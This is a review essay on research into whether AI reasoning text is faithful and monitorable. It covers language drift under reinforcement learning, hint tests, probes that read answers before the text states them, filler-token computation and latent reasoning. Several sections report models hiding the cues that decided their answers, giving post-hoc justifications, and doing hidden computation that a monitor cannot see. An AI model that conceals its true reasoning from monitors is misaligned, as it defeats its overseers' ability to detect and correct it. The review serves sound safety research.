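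The third theorem therefore does not prove that keeping reasoning readable reduces accuracy. Sullivan and Koller suggest that it may explain why DeepSeek-AI's model did slightly worse when rewarded for keeping to one language, but the theorem can hold without any change to the reasoning, so it does not predict such a loss. It also does not give the size of the trade-off, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that very little drift may be enough for good performance on some tasks.

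### What a monitor needs from the text

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove results about monitoring itself, without comparing the model to people. They consider a monitor that tries to detect some property Y of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. It may read the prompt X alone or the reasoning Z as well. Let δ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading the reasoning. Then

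0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning adds about the property once the prompt is known. If this is 0.02, measured with natural logarithms, reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

A model's reasoning can help a monitor only if it carries some information about the model's output. Reasoning that the model needs for a task meets this condition, but Anwar and colleagues prove that the condition is not sufficient. For example, the reasoning might reveal which sorting method a program uses but nothing about whether the program cheats.

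The best possible monitor in this analysis has exact information about how the model responds to any text, so it would work as well on a private code as on English. A real monitor can fail because it wrongly predicts what the model will do after writing a given text, or because it cannot detect the property even in the output. Language drift matters mainly for the first kind of failure. In theory, a monitor can avoid that failure by using the model's own probabilities to predict the output, which requires no translation.

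### Why hard tasks might cause drift

The first theorem shows that outcome-based training can lead to drift, but results vary in practice. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes runs, especially ones with very random sampling, in which models reached high accuracy while writing nonsensical tokens. However, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) that monitorability can improve early in such training if the data are varied enough.

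*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a reason to expect little drift. It proves, for a simplified setting, that the standard method of reinforcement learning settles on the fully successful model closest to the starting one. In effect, the model keeps its correct original outputs and drops the rest. If it began by writing readable English, most of its successful solutions would be in readable English too. In experiments on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model moved less from its starting point under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning that reached the same performance.

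This does not contradict Sullivan and Koller, because one paper measures distance from the model's starting point and the other measures distance from human writing. Fine-tuning on human solutions can move a model far from its starting point while bringing its output closer to human writing.

The argument is also weaker for hard tasks. The closest fully successful model is at a distance of −ln(s), by the same formula as before, where s is now the starting model's success rate. The distance is 0.69 for a model that starts with half its answers right and 4.61 for one that starts with 1 in 100 right. A model that rarely succeeds therefore has to change more, although not necessarily in its wording. Sullivan and Koller propose that new wording arises as a side effect when a model has to discover new behaviour. They expect little drift in wording when the model can already do the task, because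 training only has to bring out an existing ability.

### Experiments on three small models

To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. All three were base models, which had learned to predict text but had no further training. The task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions. It is hard enough for models this weak that it can stand in for a novel task. After searching for good settings, they trained each model by each method five times with different random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

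They could not compare the reasoning directly with human language, so they measured its legibility instead. They cut each reasoning text off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% through, and asked three other small models to guess the answer from the fragment without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the original model's final answer, even if that answer was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy before training: first answer / last answer | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Legibility difference: best versions / versions of similar accuracy |
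|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% / 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 / −0.28 |
| Gemma | 2% / 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 / −0.18 |
| Qwen | 41% / 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 / +0.01 |

The last column summarizes the difference across all cut-off points as an area under a curve. A negative number means text from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than text from fine-tuning. The number was negative for Llama and Gemma, but there was almost no difference for Qwen.

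Sullivan and Koller attribute the exception to what Qwen could already do. Before training, the models answered a question and then kept inventing and answering more until they reached the length limit. The reward counted only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was right 41% of the time, and its last answer was right in another 20% of cases, so it could reach about 61% just by learning to stop. That accounts for roughly two-thirds of its gain. The same two figures added up to only 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, so those models had to learn much more.

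The drift was mild. One problem asks how many friends Lily and Amy have made together if Lily has made 50 and Amy has made 20 more than Lily. A Gemma model trained by reinforcement learning wrote that Lily had 50 + 50 = 100 friends and that together they had 100 + 20 = 120. The sums help reach the correct total, but the model uses "Lily's total friends" for a number that isn't how many friends Lily has. Some released reasoning models produce much stranger text, including the random words and foreign characters reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*.

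Sullivan and Koller also had models read the work of other models trained the same way from the same base model. For Llama and Gemma, models trained by reinforcement learning understood each other less well than fine-tuned models did, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. If so, developers could not rely on another model trained the same way to monitor one that had drifted. Part of the gap may exist because the fine-tuned models all learned to imitate the same written solutions.

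These results fit the novelty explanation but are weak evidence for it. Only one of the three models, Qwen, was an exception, and it differs from the other two in more than its initial skill. A stronger test would train a single model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The readers were also very small models that were not given the question, so they may have failed on text that a person who had the question would follow easily.

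The experiments did not test the third theorem, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. To find out whether readable reasoning reduces accuracy, researchers would have to limit drift in the reasoning text while still allowing the model's answers to improve.

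## Experiments that alter the prompt or the reasoning steps

A model's reasoning can be readable and still leave out whatever determined the answer. Researchers can look for such omissions by changing the prompt or the reasoning text, running the model again and checking whether the answer changes. This doesn't require inspecting the model's layers.

### The hint test

The best-known experiment of this kind adds a hint to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023, showing that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion could sway a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. Young (2026) ran a large recent version with four steps in *Lie to Me*.

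1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with four options.
2. Young picks a wrong option at random, adds a hint in its favour and has the model answer again.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. In those cases only, a classifier checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. The third step can err, because a model that changes its answer for an unrelated reason has about a one-in-three chance of choosing the hinted option. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions, and keeps only those the model answers correctly without the hint.

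Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models in 2025. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. Five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, found that the models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

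DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and one told the model to use the information. Young adds that the model may have changed between the studies and the judge may have been more lenient.

The choice of classifier also matters. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young scored the same answers with a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

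| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found this option in the answer key without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

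The gap for the professor is large because the methods count different things. A phrase search counts any reasoning that mentions the professor, but the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. In 883 of 2,034 cases only the phrase-and-panel method found an acknowledgement, and in two cases only the judge did. The model rankings also depend on the method, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other.

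The right standard depends on the purpose. A passing mention of the professor is not a faithful account, because it leaves out that the professor's opinion decided the answer. It may still be enough for a monitor, which can then check whether the professor influenced the answer.

### Hints that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

A reasoning model produces its reasoning and a final answer, and the user may see only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched both texts for keywords related to the hint. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%.

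The answer format and the choice of keywords explain much of this apparent concealment. The prompt told the models to select exactly one option, and many of them answered with a single letter, giving no explanation that could misdescribe anything. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 447 of the 452 cases Young counted for the hint about the grader. The keyword lists also included everyday words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a long text may well contain by chance.

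Some individual cases are harder to excuse. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. Its final answer was the hinted option, D, with a justification about dilute urine that was not in the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B once wrote in its reasoning that it would not state that an option was false, "to avoid confusion".

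In cases like these, the final answer is a post-hoc explanation, and the reasoning reveals more about what influenced the model. Anyone monitoring for hidden influences should therefore read both. But Young notes that the reasoning is also generated text, so a match between the two would not prove that either described the computation.

### Contradictory answers with no planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and models may treat them differently from influences in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning on questions without hints. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, giving a coherent-looking argument each time. Arcuschin and colleagues think that a bias towards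 "yes" or "no" determined these answers and that the arguments merely justified them.

A systematic lean toward answering yes to both questions in a pair, or no to both, suggests a bias, because random errors should produce roughly as many of each if the questions are balanced. Contradictions alone would not show a bias, since a model that got 10% of such questions wrong at random would contradict itself on 18% of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

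*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports rates of unfaithful reasoning of 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. An earlier version reported much higher rates, including 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fourteenfold drop for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the rate depends heavily on which questions researchers include and what they count as systematic unfaithfulness.

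According to current figures, this kind of unfaithfulness is rare in reasoning models, but the test detects only influences that make the two answers contradict each other. A model that always judged the more famous of two rivers to be longer would pass, because its answers would be consistent. Arcuschin and colleagues also found models using subtly illogical steps to make a guess at a hard mathematics problem look like a proof, which the paired questions would not reveal.

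### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (final version July 2026), Zaman and Srivastava object that an omission may make an account incomplete rather than false. In their view, a hint test measures whether a model reports a known influence, which is useful to know but does not establish whether what the model did write is true.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of hint. At least 80% of the answers influenced by a hint came with reasoning that did not mention it. In those cases, replacing the whole reasoning text with an ellipsis changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and up to 60% of the time. The researchers also trained models to unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one model, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the reasoning texts they could test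 contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

If the model leaves out the hint only because it has to be selective, it should mention the hint on some other attempt. To test this, Zaman and Srivastava had each model answer every hinted question 128 times. Of the n attempts that ended in the hinted answer, c mentioned the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts drawn from the n mentions it, averaged over questions:

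faithful@k = average of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Scores barely rose for any of the three models when the hint was in the metadata or in black squares that marked an option. Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with all three kinds of hint.

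The measure rises with k almost automatically. If 10 of 100 attempts mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.84, even though 90 of the attempts omit it. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance mentions should produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the curves for metadata and black squares are flat. But the curves would also be flat if the model almost never mentioned those hints. At a rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is only 1.6%. So faithful@k cannot distinguish a model that is usually selective from one that is usually unfaithful. It is still useful in practice, because a developer who can rerun a question 16 times may discover an influence that a single text omits.

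Their last experiment separates two paths from the hint to the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, given a prompt and a reasoning text:

Direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

Indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

"Hinted reasoning" here means reasoning text that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that does not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on every task and was sometimes larger than the direct effect, so the hint worked partly through the reasoning. With the metadata hint, which simply states the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

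This is good evidence that the reasoning text affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the text is faithful. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to collect arguments for option C, and those arguments raise the probability that it answers C. A reader would be right that the arguments affected the answer but would not know why the model chose them.

The experiments also relied on an inaccurate judge. Compared with hand labels, it found only 31% of the real mentions of a hint, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava reran the ellipsis and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held. The rerun did not cover faithful@k, where false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly reported a mention in 5% of texts would have a 56% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts. The flat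 curves suggest that false alarms were rarer than that for at least some kinds of hint, but the figure of nearly 0.9 for Gemma is uncertain.

### How much of the hint evidence survives

A cue can decide a model's answer while the reasoning gives other grounds and never mentions the cue. This basic finding still holds, and Zaman and Srivastava found it too. They do not claim that all reasoning is faithful. Their defence is also weakest here, because a hint test counts only cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option, so the influence left out is usually the one that decided the answer.

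The percentages are much less reliable because they vary with the wording of the hint, the classifier and the number of attempts. A figure such as 25% or 39% therefore describes a model under only one set of conditions. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a simple wrapper around a model can achieve a perfect score. A second model checks whether the explanation credits the hint, and if it does not, the wrapper removes the hint. The proof assumes that the second model never errs and that the first always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The wrapper makes the explanation more accurate because an uncredited hint can no longer affect the answer, but it achieves this by changing the input, not by making the model more likely to acknowledge a hint it used.

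Hint tests also provide little evidence about the hard tasks on which Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring. A model needs no working memory to adopt an answer supplied by a hint, so it could fail to mention the hint and still need to write out a long plan.

### Cutting and deleting steps

Other experiments alter the reasoning instead of the prompt. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer stopped changing halfway through, it was probably determined by that point and the remaining sentences were post-hoc. They caution that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning can affect the answer without being faithful.

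*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On school mathematics problems, a deletion changed the answer 92.5% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 1.4% for Kimi-K2.5. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of these problems without written reasoning and 96% with it. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that Kimi's steps are interchangeable scaffolding. A simpler possibility is that the text repeats itself, so a later sentence still contains the number the model needs after one is deleted.

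They try to rule out such redundancy with a calculation. If a model has k independent routes to the answer, they argue, deleting a step can block at most one of them, so at most 1/k of deletions should change the answer. When GPT-5.4 judged whether a text was positive or negative, only 0.1% of deletions changed its answer. They infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. However, their inequality gives a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum. Two routes would be enough to reduce the rate to zero, because the answer would survive the loss of either one.

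High figures also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its verdict on the same kind of text after 88% of deletions, although a capable model should be able to do such a simple task with one sentence of its explanation missing. Basu and Chakraborty's method assumes that a model treats the edited text as its own reasoning. A model that detects the deletion may compensate for it or make errors because of it, and the test would then measure the model's reaction to the editing.

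### Measuring a step by its advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this problem by leaving the text as the model wrote it. They stop the reasoning just before a step and have the model finish it 50 times, then do the same just after the step. The step's importance is the change in how often the model reaches a particular answer. They call this the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

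A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the prompt plus the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the model's chance of reaching a given answer from s, and Q(s, a) is its chance of reaching that answer after it has also written a. The answer can be the correct one or the one the model originally gave. Du and colleagues mostly use the original answer because they want to explain what the model did.

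The main example is a competition geometry problem on which a model checked itself repeatedly. It first wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and later "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The first remark did not change the probability that the model would give its final answer, but the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. The remarks sound alike, although the second is more specific, and a reader who had already spotted the sign error would have known that the second remark mattered.

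If the true chance is 50%, an estimate from fifty attempts has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and a direct comparison would need about 392 attempts on each side to reliably detect a jump of 10 points. Du and colleagues instead assume that the chance stays constant between sudden jumps, which lets them pool all the attempts between one jump and the next. They call a step consequential if the jump is at least 95% likely to exceed 10 points and they can locate it at that one step. When they selected steps using half of the attempts and checked them against the other half, 97% to 99% were confirmed.

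The method is less reliable when a model's certainty increases gradually. In simulations where certainty rose steadily over five steps, the method wrongly attributed the increase to a single step 81% of the time. Du and colleagues found signs of gradual increases in at most 13% of real responses.

Consequential steps were rare. They made up 1.8% of steps for a small Qwen3 model with long reasoning switched off, and about 0.5% with it switched on. Hard competition problems almost always produced at least one, while easy school problems often produced none.

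### Whether readers can find the steps that mattered

Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could identify the consequential steps from the text. Each model received the question, the reference answer, the full response and the step to be rated. Some models were judges without special training, and others were critics trained on 80% of the responses.

The score is higher when a reader ranks the consequential steps closer to the top. A random ranking would score about 0.02, and even a perfect reader would score below 1 because the labels contain sampling error. Du and colleagues estimated this upper limit, or noise ceiling, by using half of the attempts to predict labels from the other half. The best judge reached about a ninth of the ceiling on the datasets used to train the critics, and about a sixth on a new one. The critics did better, but mainly on responses that ended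 in a wrong answer.

| Results on held-out responses from the training datasets | Response ended in a wrong answer | Response ended in a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for the score | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Share of critics' top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Noise ceiling for that share | about 61% | 72% |

In wrong responses, the consequential step is often the line where the model states its final answer. A critic can learn to flag that line, which may explain part of the difference. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to spot than good ideas. The right responses are more interesting because a consequential step in them often marks the point where the model found the solution.

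To rate a step correctly, a reader has to know how likely this particular model was to reach the same answer without it. A mathematics teacher could understand every line of a solution and still not know this. These results therefore do not show that the text is hard to follow or false. But people tend to assume that a step that looks important was important, and developers make a similar assumption when they use a model to grade another model's reasoning step by step. Du and colleagues give good reason to doubt that assumption, at least for small Qwen models and with language models as readers.

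### What a cue does to the reasoning

The advantage measure can also add detail to a hint test. Du and colleagues took 100 online posts whose authors asked whether they had behaved badly, choosing only cases where the community had clearly decided that they had. A small Qwen3 model judged each post twice, once as written and once with an added sentence saying that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong. It sided with the author on 37% of the posts as written and 95% with the added sentence.

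The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, and the share of steps that were consequential fell from 5.0% to 1.4%. The model wrote nearly as much with the cue, at about 16 steps per response compared with 19 without it.

The drop appeared both on the 58 posts where the cue changed the verdict and on the 37 where the model had sided with the author anyway. A hint test would exclude those 37 because the answer never changed, but the cue seems to have altered how the model reached it. On the five posts where the model resisted the expert, the number of consequential steps stayed about the same, though five cases are too few to support a conclusion.

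In one response with the cue, the model weighed the author's intentions at length, mentioned the expert near the end and sided with the author. A hint test that only requires a mention of the expert would count this response as faithful. But the probability that the model would side with the author was close to 100% from the first step, so weighing the author's intentions had almost no effect on the verdict.

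### What the tests leave open about the computation

A step with no advantage may still do essential work. Suppose a model writes a certain step 90% of the time and then reaches its answer in 95% of attempts, but reaches it in only 45% when it writes something else. Its chance before the step is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. The step's advantage is therefore only 0.05, too small to count as consequential, even though the alternative would cut the chance by 50 points. Du and colleagues prove the general relation, in which π is the probability that the model writes the step:

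Difference from the alternatives = A / (1 − π)

When π is close to 1, a step can be indispensable and still have almost no advantage, so the measure detects surprising steps better than routine ones. Du and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a model that reliably evaluates a logical expression one part at a time. Every part is necessary, but none changes the expected outcome.

The same point limits one of their broader conclusions. With long reasoning switched on, a right answer was likely from the first step onwards in 61% of responses, up from 24%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But a high chance of success at the start means only that the model will probably reach the right answer, and it may still have to write out every step to do so.

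All of these experiments record only a model's inputs and outputs, and different computations can produce the same pattern. For example, the invented model adds digits to test whether 9 divides 7,326 but writes about multiplication. A hint test would miss this mismatch because nobody planted a hint. Deleting the multiplication might leave the answer unchanged, which would suggest that the model did not need it but would not show that the model added digits. If deleting it did change the answer, the model might be using the words to encode something else.

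The tests also cannot establish when a model's answer became fixed. A planted cue might determine the answer before the reasoning begins, or influence it gradually through the text, as Zaman and Srivastava's indirect effects suggest sometimes happens. Measurements of internal states can help to separate these cases. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which such measurements, taken before any reasoning appeared, were as good at predicting the use of a hint as a monitor that read the whole text.

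## Experiments that look at internal computation

Researchers can also look at the vectors in a model's layers and change them to see how this affects the answer. They have done this mainly on simple tasks and often on small models, so the results are better evidence of what can happen inside a model than of how often it happens.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found two paths running at the same time. One estimates the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" into a value near 92. The other computes only the last digit, using the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.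 The estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The part about 6 and 9 is close to what the model did, but the researchers found no step that carried the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in human text and learned to add through a separate part of its training, so its explanation did not have to match its method.

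The model gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce that answer. If the model had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to reach the answer.

A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. To find the paths, the researchers therefore trained a substitute, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, that imitates part of the original model using more interpretable units. It has 30 million of these units, called features, and only a few are active at a time. To see what the addition features respond to, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, dropped the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

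The result describes the substitute, so the researchers checked it by changing features in the original model. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the right answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

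The method explains only part of the model's computation. The substitute does not match the original exactly, and an error term that nobody can interpret makes up the difference. The substitute also copies the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only a small fraction of what the model was doing. So the evidence that the two paths exist is stronger than the evidence that the model never carries a 1.

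Other computations in the same model look more like human reasoning. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin, although it never wrote "Texas". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active, so an explanation that mentioned only the step through Texas would be accurate but incomplete. Whether an explanation in human terms is faithful can therefore depend on the problem.

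### Answers settled before the text reaches them

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how early a reasoning model's final answer can be predicted, and whether a reader of the text could predict it as early. They used DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice tests: MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recalling facts, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. At points throughout the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways.

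- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's vectors, predicted the option.
- In forced answering, they cut the text off and had the model answer immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named an option only if the text had indicated one.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor became accurate later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure this as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise as the text gets longer. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS (0.435 and 0.227), whose text lagged behind its internal state even on hard questions.

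In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe predicted the model's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

Model size mattered too. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could read the answer early for the largest model, but its accuracy started near chance for a version with 1.5 billion parameters. This supports the concern that more capable models will need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

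A model may still change an answer that a probe can predict. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for an older version of the language. At step 38 the model stated which version the question was about, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to a different answer. Such corrections seem to be uncommon on easy questions. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, the model used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of its original accuracy.

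The monitor's instructions also account for some of the gap, because when a model considers every option before choosing, its text indicates the choice late. The text is unfaithful when it expresses doubt that is absent from the model's internal state, but checking the alternatives is not dishonest in itself.

The same data are relevant to the dispute over whether words like "aha" mean anything. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout. Steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization made up 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% in the others. These expressions therefore give some information about uncertainty, but they also appear when the probe detects none. Their timing varied by model and dataset. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a jump in the probe's prediction on MMLU-Redux, but not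 on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the words tended to come before the jump.

### Computation behind meaningless tokens

Models can also do useful computation while the text contains nothing relevant to the problem. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models problems to answer immediately. In the main comparison, each prompt began with ten solved examples. One version included the numbers from 1 to 100 between each example's question and answer, and again after the new question. This filler was the same for every problem, so it gave no information about any of them.

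| Accuracy without filler / with filler | Arithmetic with 5 to 7 operations | Multiplying four-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% / 57.0% | 71.8% / 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% / 61.7% | 96.0% / 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% / 32.7% | 70.6% / 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% / 13.4% | 42.2% / 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% / 9.7% | 69.6% / 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on the arithmetic, but it had to write the filler itself, and selection effects may have inflated the gain. Baherwani and colleagues note that ordinary written reasoning helps much more than filler.

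Each filler token gives the model another set of vectors to work with at every layer. However, a fixed token cannot pass a result back to an early layer, so filler allows more work in parallel but not a longer chain of dependent steps. It therefore does not weaken Korbak and colleagues' argument that long chains require written tokens.

The choice of filler matters, so extra computation does not fully explain the benefit. When Qwen3-235B counted the variables in a piece of code, a list of animal names helped it much more than Fibonacci numbers did. Copying the vectors from the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, at any of the first 30 or so layers, recovered over 90% of the difference. On one version of the multiplication task, the benefit remained even when the researchers prevented the filler from receiving any information about the question. In that case, the model could not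 have been working on the problem in the filler's vectors, and the researchers do not know what caused the gain.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler could help a model pursue a goal that its text would not reveal. A system prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. The model did so for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its other multiplications were as accurate as before. Filler did not significantly improve performance on two harder rules. This is a modest form of hidden reasoning, because a product is odd only when both numbers are odd, which the model could tell from the last digit of each number. They do not claim that filler would help a model evade a monitor in realistic conditions.

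### How latent reasoning works

Filler leaves the model's design unchanged. In 2024 Hao and colleagues introduced a design called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", that replaces written steps with vectors. Instead of choosing a token to feed back in, Coconut feeds back the last layer's vector itself. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, describe the difference in terms equivalent to these:

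Written reasoning: next input = E(token), where the token is drawn from softmax(W · hₜ)

Latent reasoning: next input = hₜ

Here hₜ is the last layer's vector at step t, W turns it into a score for each token, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and E looks up the vector for the chosen token. After a set number of latent steps, often six, the model writes its answer in ordinary text.

This removes the bottleneck in Korbak and colleagues' argument, because a result from the last layer can return to the first layer without first being converted into a word. Hao and colleagues also hoped that one vector could hold several possible next steps, so the model could explore them in parallel.

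Coconut trains a model on worked solutions, replacing the written steps with latent ones in stages until no written steps remain. A later method, CODI, trains one model to reason with either written or latent steps and pushes its internal state just before the answer to match in both cases.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) compared these methods on two small models, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The two tasks were school mathematics and ProsQA, which gives rules of the form "every A is a B" and asks which category something belongs to.

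| Accuracy | Mathematics, GPT-2 | Mathematics, Llama | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 16.8% | 30.1% | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| Written reasoning | 41.6% | 59.4% | 74.2% | 95.2% |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 35.7% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| CODI | 42.2% | 56.0% | 81.6% | 99.0% |

Latent reasoning takes less compute. On the mathematics problems, GPT-2 produced about 31 tokens per problem with written reasoning and 9 with Coconut. Latent reasoning also appears to be more accurate on ProsQA, but later tests cast doubt on whether the latent steps cause the improvement.

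### Whether the latent steps do the work

Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut latent reasoning short and had the models answer early. On ProsQA and a similar task, the models rarely needed any latent steps to give the same answers as with full reasoning, while models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. They then trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning, so that all three modes had the same training data. On both logic tasks, Coconut had the same accuracy whether it answered immediately or used latent steps, and CODI's two scores were within 0.4 points of each other. The advantage of latent reasoning models over models without reasoning therefore probably comes from training on worked solutions.

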